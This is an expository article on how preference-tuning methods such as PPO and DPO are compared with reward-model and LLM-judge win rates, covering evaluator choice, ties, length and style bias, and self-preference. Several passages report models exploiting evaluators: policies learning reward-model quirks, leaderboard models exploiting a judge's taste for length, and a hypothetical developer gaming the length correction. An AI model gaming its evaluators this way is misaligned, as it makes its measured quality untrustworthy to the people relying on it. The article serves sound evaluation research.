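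The other is error in the evaluator. The theorem assumes the preference probabilities are known, but in practice a reward model estimates them. If it scores long answers too highly, models that write long answers will get inflated win rates. Zhang and Ranganath avoided this problem in their experiments by training an evaluator, relabeling the preference data with it, and scoring the tuned models with it, which made the evaluator correct by definition.

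### Training, held-out and gold reward models

The meaning of a reward win rate depends on which reward model does the scoring. The training reward model is the one whose score a method was optimized to raise. Its score is useful for checking that training worked, because a PPO model that can't beat the SFT model on it probably has a bug or bad settings. It is a poor way to compare PPO with DPO, because PPO trains on thousands of this model's scores and standard DPO doesn't use them.

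A held-out reward model, which none of the compared methods trained on, removes that advantage. But developers often use a reward model to label the pairs for DPO, and that model is then not held out for DPO either. Even a held-out model may share faults with the one used in training if both learned from the same preference data. Agreement between two closely related reward models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated ones.

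A gold evaluator is a reward model or judge that researchers treat as the truth in an experiment. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual design, which Gao and colleagues introduced. A large reward model labels the pairs in place of human annotators, and smaller reward models learn from its labels. Researchers can then measure the "true" quality of any policy without collecting human ratings. The gold score shows how well a method optimizes a known target, but not whether people would like the results.

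Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, show how much can depend on the choice of scorer. They were studying racial bias in language models, and as a sanity check they scored 1,000 answers from each model with two reward models, ArmoRM and OffsetBias. The average rewards were:

| Model | ArmoRM | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untuned | 0.062 | −6.837 |
| with DPO | 0.071 | −6.324 |
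| with ORPO | 0.062 | −7.004 |
| with RLOO | 0.064 | −7.098 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (Meta's tuned version) | 0.095 | −4.742 |

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) is a version of REINFORCE that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt.

The two reward models' raw scores can't be compared directly, but each change can be expressed as a share of the gap between untuned Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct. The reward models agree closely on DPO, which closes 27 percent of that gap by ArmoRM's scores and 24 percent by OffsetBias's. RLOO closes 6 percent by ArmoRM's scores but moves 12 percent in the wrong direction by OffsetBias's. It therefore ranks second of the three methods by ArmoRM's scores and last by OffsetBias's, below the untuned model. Barnhart and colleagues give no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

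The paper gives conflicting names for the reward model RLOO trained on, OffsetBias in the main text and ArmoRM in a footnote. If it was OffsetBias, the training failed, because RLOO lowered the score it was supposed to raise. If it was ArmoRM, RLOO gained slightly on its training reward model and lost on a held-out one, as one would expect if it had learned the quirks of the model it trained on.

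### A comparison with a known truth

Sun and colleagues ran a larger experiment using Nemotron-4-340B-RM, then one of the leading reward models, as the gold evaluator. They had it score answers to 120,000 prompts from real chatbot users, and paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a random one. They then tuned SFT versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and scored the results with the same evaluator. One of the methods was their own, RPO, which trains the policy to match the size of the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers, whereas DPO uses only which answer scored higher.

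These are the 70B results on 805 AlpacaEval prompts, in order of mean reward:

| Method | Reward model used online | Mean reward | Win rate over SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 5.671 | 50 |
| RLOO | learned from the pairs | 5.685 | 53.8 |
| RPO, online | learned from the pairs | 5.695 | 52.2 |
| KTO | – | 5.799 | 68.2 |
| SimPO | – | 5.907 | 77.0 |
| RPO, offline | – | 5.910 | 80.9 |
| RLOO | gold | 5.924 | 76.1 |
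| DPO | – | 5.926 | 82.2 |
| RPO, online | gold | 5.992 | 85.5 |

Mean reward and win rate rank the methods differently here too. RLOO with the gold reward model has a higher mean reward than offline RPO, but its win rate is almost five points lower. It is level with DPO on mean reward, and its win rate is six points below DPO's. RLOO must have won by larger margins or lost by smaller ones. Sun and colleagues ran each 70B method only once, so another run might change these rankings.

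The reward model used online mattered more than the method. With the 8B model, on prompts from the same source as the training prompts, online RPO beat the SFT model 78.6 percent of the time when it had access to the gold evaluator during training. Offline DPO beat the SFT model 70.5 percent of the time. When online RPO had to use a reward model learned from the labeled pairs, it won only 57.3 percent of the time, even though the learned model's score kept rising. Online RPO therefore did better than offline DPO only with gold access. A team whose ground truth is a set of human labels doesn't have that access, so its situation is closer to the runs with a learned reward model, where offline DPO did better.

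Sun and colleagues also argue that their set-up is a better testbed than MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a judge model grades answers, because their metrics rose clearly during training while the MT-Bench score fluctuated. The smooth curves make methods easier to tell apart, but the gold evaluator also produced the training labels, so its score was bound to follow training more closely than an outside benchmark would.

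### Whether benchmark accuracy identifies a good evaluator

Someone who needs a held-out reward model will probably look at a leaderboard. Most reward-model benchmarks, including RewardBench, the best known, consist of pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. They report accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher.

A reward model's accuracy only weakly predicts how well it works in training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with the quality of the resulting policies, and that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that better benchmarks haven't brought matching gains in downstream use.

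Part of the problem is how benchmarks choose their pairs. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 reward models with 16 benchmark designs, mostly on math problems. They measured how far each reward model's score diverged from true quality as best-of-N selected harder for that score, then checked how well each design predicted the divergence. The design of RewardBench's math section, which pairs human-written solutions with wrong ones from GPT-4, predicted almost none of it (r² between 0.01 and 0.03, where 1 is perfect prediction). The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and GPT-4's wrong answers tended to be wordier, so a reward model could often distinguish them without checking the math. A design with three correct and three incorrect solutions to each problem, drawn from many models, raised r² to between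 0.84 and 0.94.

This matters for a head-to-head comparison because the competing policies usually start from the same SFT model and write similar answers. If a reward model can pass a benchmark by recognizing the source of each answer, the benchmark doesn't test whether it can tell similar answers apart. Kim and colleagues warn against tuning a benchmark too closely to their measure, though. One design with a correlation near 0.9 predicted PPO results less well than another design, with an r² of 0.74 against more than 0.83.

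Shinoda and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in 2026 with newer reward models. They reduced small reward models' reliance on features such as length, bold text and exclamation marks by resetting the neurons that tracked them, fewer than 2 percent of the total. They then used various reward models to label pairs, trained Llama 3 8B on the pairs with DPO, and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

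| Reward model that labeled the pairs | RewardBench accuracy (%) | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF, 70B | 96.6 | 49.6 | 40.6 |
| GRM, 2B | 89.0 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| GRM with neurons reset | 89.1 | 50.1 | 41.9 |
| GRM with a length penalty | 89.1 | 40.2 | 44.5 |

The 2B model with reset neurons did slightly better than a model 35 times its size, despite being 7.5 points less accurate on RewardBench. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy didn't correlate with the quality of the tuned models, which is a little strong given that they tested only three reward models and their variants. When they tuned Gemma 2 9B instead of Llama, INF produced the highest plain win rate of all. Still, a lead of several points on RewardBench doesn't guarantee a better tuned model. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, also found that robustness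 matters in training. Answers from models tuned with their more robust reward models won up to 59 percent of comparisons against answers obtained with a standard one.

All of these studies tested reward models for training, and a reward model that is good for training isn't necessarily good for evaluation. The clearest evidence comes from an older experiment in *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used nine reward models to label answers, tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each set of labels with DPO, and put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. After 12,190 votes, a reward model's accuracy on human preference pairs was the best predictor of how people rated the model tuned on its labels. Its ability to rank 20 existing language models as people did had almost no predictive value.

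Some of their results, with accuracy and rank correlation measured on hard prompts (a rank correlation of 1 means the same order as people's):

| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Rank correlation | Arena score of tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 0.93 | 1216 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1 | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias | 59.1 | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 60.6 | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 0.95 | 1173 |
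| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3 | 0.86 | 1172 |

Skywork-Gemma was the least accurate on single pairs but the best of these six at ranking whole models. This is possible because random errors on individual answers average out over many prompts, while a consistent bias toward one kind of answer does not. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which judges answers by length. It was 59.8 percent accurate, ahead of several real reward models, but its rank correlation was only 0.34.

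Rank correlation is the more relevant figure for ranking methods, as Frick and colleagues suggest. It gives some reason to trust ArmoRM's assessment of RLOO over OffsetBias's, provided that ArmoRM wasn't the reward model used in training. But 20 models from different developers are much easier to rank than a DPO model and a PPO model with the same parent model, so a correlation of 0.95 may not hold when comparing methods.

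Nemotron-4-340B, which Sun and colleagues used as the "gold" standard in their experiment, produced the lowest Arena score of the nine in the table. The model tuned with it scored 1172, no better than its 1178 before tuning, given the margins of error.

The most direct check is to have people pick the better answer in some pairs from the compared methods. Suppose people are evenly split between PPO and DPO on 200 pairs, and the reward model disagrees with them on 60. If its errors favor each method equally, the reward win rate is still 50 percent. If all 60 favor PPO, PPO's win rate rises to 80 percent. The reward model's accuracy is 70 percent in both cases, so evaluators also need to check which method the errors favor.

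### Reward models and evaluation metrics as one subject

Machine translation researchers have long distinguished between scoring single outputs correctly (segment-level performance) and ranking whole systems correctly (system-level performance). Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that people who build reward models keep rediscovering such lessons because they rarely read the literature on evaluation metrics. Reward models and learned metrics both give a generated text a score meant to match human judgment, yet fewer than 10 percent of the citations in Gehrmann's analysis went from one field to the other.

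Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard translation pairs from a multilingual version of RewardBench to show what reward-model researchers may be missing. On translations from English into Chinese, it picked the better one 86 percent of the time, against 80 percent for GPT-4o. It also beat GPT-4o on translations from English into German, 68 percent to 61. It did much worse on translations into English, scoring 59 percent from Chinese against GPT-4o's 77. A second test measured how well metrics and models judge whether a source article supports a summary. A metric trained for that purpose beat every prompted language model that Gehrmann tried. These experiments are small, and the second metric had the advantage of training on the same kind of data, but they suggest that a comparison limited to translation or summarization should include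 a specialized metric.

Gehrmann also criticizes reward-model benchmarks for ignoring calibration, which is whether the sizes of scores are accurate. A reward model trained on pairs is calibrated if people prefer the higher-scoring answer as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the difference in scores. Anyone with a few hundred human-labeled pairs can check this by grouping them by score difference. Poor calibration distorts the mean reward gap and the average predicted probability. It affects the reward win rate less, because stretching or shrinking all the differences doesn't change which answer scores higher.

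Despite the overlap, Gehrmann doesn't want the two fields to merge. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, so a model that supplies the training signal shouldn't also supply the final score. Reward models also have to reflect the policies of the organization that uses them, such as which requests to refuse. One built for a company with unusually strict rules might do badly on a public benchmark but still be the right evaluator for that company's models.

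## How a judge model produces a win rate

A judge model's choice between two answers can depend on the wording of the instructions and on which answer comes first, so experimenters have to settle on a procedure before reporting a win rate.

### One comparison from start to finish

For the user who wanted to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, the experimenters fill in a template with the question, the PPO model's answer as A, the DPO model's answer as B, and the criteria for judging. The criteria can be very short. In one of the two templates that Rafailov and colleagues used for Reddit summaries, GPT-4 only had to pick the summary that better covered the post's important points. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a rubric that depended on whether the reader was an adult or a child. ArenaHard's judge first writes its own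 answer to the question, then reasons about the two answers and grades the comparison on a five-point scale (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024, *Style Outweighs Substance*).

The judge then gets the same question with the answers swapped. This guards against position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because of its place in the prompt. Position bias can also cause cycles in a ranking. If the judge picks the DPO answer both times, DPO wins. If it picks whichever answer is labeled A both times, it has chosen each answer once, and Wiliński and colleagues count the prompt as a tie.

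A bare verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. The probabilities that the judge gives to the tokens "A" and "B" do. Suppose the judge puts 70 percent on the PPO answer when it comes first and 40 percent when it comes second. By verdicts this is a tie, but the average probability gives PPO 55 percent of the prompt. The win rate is then an average over the $n$ prompts:

$$\text{judge win rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

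Here $v_i$ is either the average probability or, with plain verdicts, 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie.

Token probabilities can be badly calibrated, though. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found that they were off by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.12 for probabilities the judge stated when asked.

Asking the judge in both orders doubles the number of calls. AlpacaEval avoids the second call by randomizing the order for each prompt, so that position bias favors neither method on average. Random order still pulls the win rate toward 50 percent, because the prompts decided by position split evenly between the methods. Suppose position decides the verdict on 30 percent of prompts, and the judge prefers method X on 70 percent of the rest. With random order, X's win rate is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 64 percent. If the experimenters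 instead ask in both orders and drop the prompts where the verdict changes with the order, it is 70 percent.

### What to do with ties

Wiliński and colleagues publish enough counts to show how much this matters. They tuned small Qwen and Gemma models in several ways and compared each one with the original model on the same 400 prompts for adult readers and for children. One method, "direct reward", is reinforcement learning on helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a larger Gemma model. Their own method, PARED, learns a reward from example answers.

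For Qwen with direct reward, the judge's verdicts came to 404 wins, 154 losses and 242 ties. Without the ties, the win rate is 404/558 = 72.4 percent, which is the figure in the paper. With each tie as half a win, it is (404 + 121)/800 = 65.6 percent. The last column below applies the same calculation to other rows:

| Model and method | Wins | Losses | Ties | Ties dropped (%) | Ties as half (%) |
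|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, direct reward | 404 | 154 | 242 | 72.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen, PARED | 439 | 170 | 191 | 72.1 | 66.8 |
| Gemma, direct reward | 236 | 109 | 455 | 68.4 | 57.9 |
| Gemma, SFT then PARED | 352 | 218 | 230 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
| Gemma, DPO | 138 | 155 | 507 | 47.1 | 48.9 |

How ties are counted changes the ranking of the methods for both models. On Gemma, direct reward leads SFT with PARED by 6.6 points when ties are excluded, but trails it by half a point when each tie counts as half a win. The order reverses because 57 percent of direct reward's comparisons were ties, compared with 29 percent for SFT with PARED.

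If ties are dropped, the win rate shows how often a method's answer was better when the judge could tell the two apart. Counting each tie as half a win measures the method's advantage over all the prompts. The second figure is usually more useful for choosing a model to deploy, because users receive the tied answers too. It is best to publish the number of wins, losses and ties so that readers can calculate either figure.

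Dropping ties also shrinks the sample. In the Gemma DPO row, 507 of the 800 comparisons were ties, so the 47.1 percent win rate is based on the other 293. Ties were likely common because DPO had barely changed the model in only 250 steps at a low learning rate. But a tie under this protocol could also mean that the judge was too weak to detect a real difference.

Agreement rates also depend on ties. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots, reports that pairs of judge models gave the same verdict 66 to 76 percent of the time when ties counted as a verdict, and 82 to 91 percent of the time on items where neither judge called a tie. It cites a 2023 study in which people agreed with each other about 63 percent of the time with ties and 81 percent without. A claim that a judge agrees with people 80 percent of the time therefore means little unless the reader knows how the study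 handled ties.

### Pairwise verdicts and separate grades

A judge can also grade each answer separately, say from 0 to 100, instead of comparing answers. This takes far fewer judgments when there are many methods. With seven methods and 500 prompts, the judge gives 3,500 grades, whereas comparing every pair in both orders takes 21,000 verdicts. Separate grades also avoid position bias, because the judge gets only one answer at a time.

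However, grades can look accurate overall and still be a poor way to choose between answers to the same prompt. Landesberg had GPT-5 grade four answers, all from versions of Llama, to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores that came with the data, which many teams would accept. But when Landesberg used the grades to choose one of the four answers, the improvement over random choice was only 21 percent of what perfect choices would have achieved. The chosen answer was the best one 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random choice.

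Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and those answers received low scores from both GPT-5 and the reference. Differences between prompts accounted for about 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's grades and 81 percent in the reference scores. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27. The differences between prompts cancel when two methods answer the same prompts, as prompt offsets do in reward models, leaving only the weaker signal within each prompt.

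Coarse grades made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on the 100-point scale, so two answers to a prompt got the same grade in 67 percent of pairs. Landesberg then took 7,000 pairs and asked GPT-5 directly which answer was better, with a tie as a permitted reply:

| | Separate grades | Pairwise verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ties (%) | 59.8 | 3.9 |
| Correct choices, ties as half (%) | 60.5 | 80.6 |
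| Share of possible improvement achieved (%) | 21.1 | 61.2 |

GPT-5 gave tied grades to 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. When prompted to compare instead, it picked a winner in 97.9 percent of these pairs and was right 78.5 percent of the time.

These results favor pairwise judging, with some reservations. The 7,000 pairs include 500 with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which the judge almost always spotted, so the absolute figures are inflated. The improvement was less reliable when Landesberg tested pairwise judging on the harder task of choosing one answer from four. Landesberg also cites other work in which side-by-side comparison amplified a judge's biases.

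As with reward scores, random errors matter less for ranking whole methods, and Landesberg accepts overall measures for that purpose. But a team that uses grades should compare the methods' average grades instead of counting wins, because most of the comparisons would be ties.

### How well judges agree with people

The papers that introduced DPO and KTO both checked GPT-4 against human judges. For the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues recruited 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, who each judged 25 pairs of Reddit summaries. One summary in every pair came from PPO at temperature 0, its best setting. The other came from DPO, from the SFT model, or from PPO at temperature 1, which the researchers chose as a poor competitor. Two people judged each pair that included DPO or PPO at temperature 1, and one person judged each pair that included the SFT model.

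GPT-4 judged the summaries with two prompts. The simple one asked which summary covered the important points better, and the other also asked which was more concise. All figures are percentages:

| | DPO | SFT | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate by people | 58 | 43 | 17 |
| Win rate by GPT-4, simple prompt | 47 | 27 | 13 |
| Win rate by GPT-4, concise prompt | 54 | 32 | 12 |
| GPT-4 agrees with a person, simple prompt | 70 | 77 | 86 |
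| GPT-4 agrees with a person, concise prompt | 67 | 79 | 85 |
| Two people agree | 65 | – | 87 |

Rafailov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for people because it agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other. But the winner depended on the prompt's wording. People ranked DPO ahead of PPO, and so did GPT-4 with the concise prompt. With the simple prompt it ranked PPO ahead, even though its agreement with people on the DPO pairs was slightly higher (70 percent, compared with 67 for the concise prompt). As with reward models, the agreement rate doesn't show which method the errors favor.

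Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because it matched human judgments better. This was sensible, but a team without such judgments couldn't have known which prompt to trust.

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) sampled 256 conversations from the OpenAssistant data set and removed those that needed special knowledge, such as coding, which left 214. For each conversation, workers hired through an annotation service chose between the answer in the data set and one from a Mistral 7B model tuned with KTO or DPO. They preferred the KTO model's answer to the data set's 72.9 percent of the time, and the DPO model's 62.1 percent of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2 and 60.0 percent. GPT-4 agreed with individual human verdicts 68.7 percent of the time for KTO and 65.9 percent for DPO.

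Humans and GPT-4 both ranked KTO first, but its lead was 10.8 points by human verdicts and 5.2 by GPT-4's, and only the human result was statistically significant. Random errors by a judge would shrink the lead because they pull every win rate toward 50 percent, though this can be corrected for. But the two results aren't quite comparable. GPT-4's margins of error imply about 470 comparisons per method, so it must have judged many prompts that people didn't.

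Current judges are much stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023, but they still differ from people. For *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a website where people submit a data set and a question, then vote between two anonymous reports written by AI agents. They had three judge models evaluate 500 of these pairs. People chose the report with more figures 13.0 percent more often than the judges did on average, and the one with more pages 11.3 percent more often. The judges more often chose the report whose agent had made more tool calls and generated more files, and in their explanations they put more weight on validation and consistent numbers. A careful reader might side with the judges, but a win rate from these judges would not estimate what users prefer.

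Agreement was also poor in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected human verdicts on chatbot answers that contain advertising. Eight judge models voted on each pair, and the majority matched the human label only 48 to 50 percent of the time. Guessing among the three labels, which included a tie, would match about 33 percent of the time. Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned on human preferences for this task did better than the panel.

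*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) gives a reason to doubt studies that report judges are more reliable than people. Such studies usually compare a judge's agreement with the pooled human label to one person's agreement with another, which favors the judge because pooling removes some individual errors. Suppose three people are each right 80 percent of the time, independently, on questions with two possible verdicts. Any two of them agree on 68 percent of questions. A judge that is also right 80 percent of the time agrees with their majority on 74 percent, so it looks more reliable than a person even though it is equally accurate. With a matched human baseline, people did better than judges overall on all three benchmarks, which included tasks such as summarizing code and writing commit messages (short notes that describe a change to a program).

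A judge can also be consistent and still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, cites two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. Asking the same judge twice therefore can't replace checking its scores against human ratings. That check should use answers from the methods under comparison, because a judge's accuracy on general chat may not carry over to advertising or data analysis.

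### Length bias

Rafailov and colleagues added the request for concision because GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The same preference affected AlpacaEval, whose fixed baseline is GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking models to be brief or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9 percent when asked to be brief and 64.3 percent when asked to be detailed.

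Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each prompt from three terms:

$$P(\text{model } m \text{ beats baseline } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\big(\Delta/s\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

The first term is the model's overall advantage over the baseline. In the second, $\Delta$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from being longer still. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures how strongly length affects this model's results. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$ for the baseline, and the $\psi$ values let the effect of that difficulty vary between models.

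To get the length-controlled win rate, one fits the regression, sets the length term to zero for every prompt, and averages the predicted probabilities. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. A simplified example omits the prompt term and assumes that the model term is −0.2, $\phi_m$ is 0.8, and every answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, and removing it lowers the predicted win rate from σ(0.41) = 60 percent to σ(−0.2) = 45 percent.

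A developer could exploit the length correction by cutting a model's answers short on prompts it handles badly. The regression would then attribute those losses to length, and removing the length term would raise the score. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues also add a weak penalty on large values of $\phi_m$, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first.

After the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent, depending on whether it was told to be brief or detailed. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but this improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

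The main objection to the adjustment is that length can be a real effect of a method. Dubois and colleagues call length an undesirable mediator, meaning that a model's effect on the verdict through length should not count. That is right if the extra words are padding. But a preference-tuning method might teach a model to include a safety warning or worked example that its rival leaves out. The answers then get longer because they get better, and the regression can remove some of the credit for the improvement. The people who voted in DSArena preferred reports with more pages, and it would be odd to treat that preference as entirely mistaken.

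Long answers can also be a real fault of a method. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that DPO without an SFT stage made answers much longer, and that the models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. KTO without SFT kept answers about the same length. Estimating how good the DPO model would be with shorter answers doesn't measure the model that was actually trained.

One argument for adjusting for length is what happened to AlpacaEval without it. AlpacaEval originally had no length adjustment because people in its data also preferred longer answers. Once it became a public leaderboard, models exploited the judge's preference for length, probably well beyond what people would have rewarded. When Dubois and colleagues applied the adjustment, open models tuned with RLHF fell furthest in the rankings.

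Newer judges don't automatically favor longer answers. In one experiment, Wiliński and colleagues trained a Qwen model on a reward that rose with length, and its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, its win rate against the original model was 58.1 percent, down from 79.0 percent for the SFT model it started from. Another version, whose reward they kept updating during training, stayed near 648 tokens and reached 85.8 percent. The longer answers may have had other faults, so this doesn't prove that the judge is free of length bias, but any such bias was too weak to keep the win rate from falling.

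When comparing methods, it makes sense to report the plain win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average answer length. If both win rates put the same method first, length isn't deciding the result. If they put different methods first, as they did for DPO and ORPO in the experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, somebody has to read a sample of the longer answers and decide whether the extra text is useful.

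### Style over substance

Length is easy to measure and therefore fairly easy to adjust for. Tone and formatting are harder. Feuer and colleagues modified the ArenaHard prompt so that the judge gave a verdict on five criteria (correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness) as well as an overall verdict. They then checked how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores. The average correlations for four judges, two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were:

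| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

This doesn't prove that style caused the verdicts. A judge that had already settled on a favorite might simply have given it the better mark for style. A second experiment is more convincing because it changed the answers. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of their highest-scoring model, a Llama 3 8B tuned with DPO, and rewrote them in several ways. For one version they changed an important fact in every answer, for example by turning "always" into "never". For the others, GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers with instructions to leave the facts alone. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the score fell by these amounts:

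| Change to the answers | Loss of score (%) |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8 |
| One important fact wrong | 13 |
| As short as possible | 63 |
| Sarcastic tone | 96 |

The comparison is a little unfair, since one false statement is a small part of a long answer, while sarcasm runs through all of it. The judge was also a small model that may have lacked the information to detect the error. Even so, it penalized rude answers about seven times as much as wrong ones, although a wrong answer would usually be worse for the user.

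In an earlier example from Rafailov and colleagues, a user asked what 7 plus 2 is. The DPO model answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The data set's stored answer was 11. GPT-4 preferred 11, calling it direct and accurate.

As an alternative to judges, Feuer and colleagues assembled SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction following and safety into 152,380 test items with known correct answers. They report that judge preferences didn't correlate with these measures. They also compared how older leaderboards ranked eight leading models. ArenaHard's rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with the human votes on Chatbot Arena, but only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers.

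Human votes didn't track those tests very closely either. Chatbot Arena's correlation was 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench. So part of the gap comes from the difference between being preferred and being correct, and even a judge that imitated human voters perfectly would have that part. These correlations are all imprecise because they come from only eight models.

Feuer and colleagues tested judges from 2023 and 2024. The emphasis on validation and statistical support in DSArena suggests that current judges give more weight to substance. DSArena didn't plant errors in the reports, though, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the judges would miss. Anyone can repeat the experiment with a current judge by inserting one false claim into each of a hundred answers and counting how many verdicts change. Testing the method on questions with known answers, alongside the judge, also shows whether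 it lost accuracy while gaining wins.

### Judges related to the models they judge

Judges also tend to favor their own writing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* summarizes early work that found judges could recognize their own answers and preferred them, and later work that linked this self-preference to how familiar the text is to the judge. The judge is rarely one of the models in a comparison of preference-tuning methods, but it may have written their SFT examples or labeled their preference pairs.

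In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this indirect form of the bias. They had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answer 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, the students, on each teacher's answers. The teachers judged the students against each other on ArenaHard and AlpacaEval 2.

The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. For each student in a pair, the calculation starts with the student's win rate under its own teacher, subtracts the average of its win rates under both teachers, and divides the result by that average. The score is the mean for the two students. If each student wins 60 percent of the time when its own teacher judges and 40 percent when the other teacher does, the score is (60 − 50)/50 = 20 percent.

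| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students (%) | Qwen 2.5 14B students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1 | 1.7 |

For two evenly matched students, a score of 23.6 percent means each wins about 62 percent of the time with one judge and 38 percent with the other. That gap is larger than most of the differences between preference-tuning methods. But the effect is absent when GPT-4o and Llama are the judges. All the large scores involve Gemini, so the bias may depend on how much the two judges' preferences differ. A score near zero doesn't show that the judges are unbiased, because GPT-4o and Llama could both overrate the same style and so agree with each other but not with people.

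Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the teacher, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The score was 8.9 percent when the judge was a different model from the teacher's series, and 2.8 percent when it came from an older series by the same company. The score also depended on the training method. It was 23.6 percent when the student was fine-tuned on the teacher's own answers, but 5.2 percent with DPO, where the student wrote both answers in each pair and the teacher only picked the better one.

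Much of the judge's bias should cancel in a comparison of preference-tuning methods if every method starts from the same SFT model and learns from the same labels. The bias can still favor a method that picks up more of the labeler's style. It is a bigger problem when the methods learn from different sources. For example, GPT-4o would be a poor choice of judge for comparing a DPO model that learned from GPT-4o's labels with a PPO model whose reward model learned from people's labels.

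The judges favored their own students even though they did about as well as guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to identify those students' answers. A small text classifier could tell the three students apart 82 percent of the time, so the answers did contain detectable traces of the teachers. Style accounts for part of the favoritism. In a version of the experiment with Gemini 2.0 as a judge, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent after another model rewrote the answers to neutralize their style. Neutralizing the format instead lowered it to 9.8 percent.

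Removing the bias from an existing judge is harder. Li and colleagues tested several methods by having GPT-4 judge human-labeled pairs that each included an answer from a student of GPT-4. They measured how much more often the judge wrongly favored its student than it wrongly favored the rival. This excess was 17.8 points at first, 18.3 after changing the prompt, 18.7 after paraphrasing the answers, and 15.6 after asking the judge to reason first. Only contextual calibration, which measures the judge's bias on a separate set of examples and adjusts the scores to compensate, made a large difference, lowering the excess to 7.3.

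A simpler precaution is to choose a judge unrelated to the models used in training. Wiliński and colleagues tried to keep the model families separate by using GPT-5.1 for the example answers, Gemma for the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, and Gemini as the judge. But Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, so the judge may share some preferences with the model that supplied the training scores.

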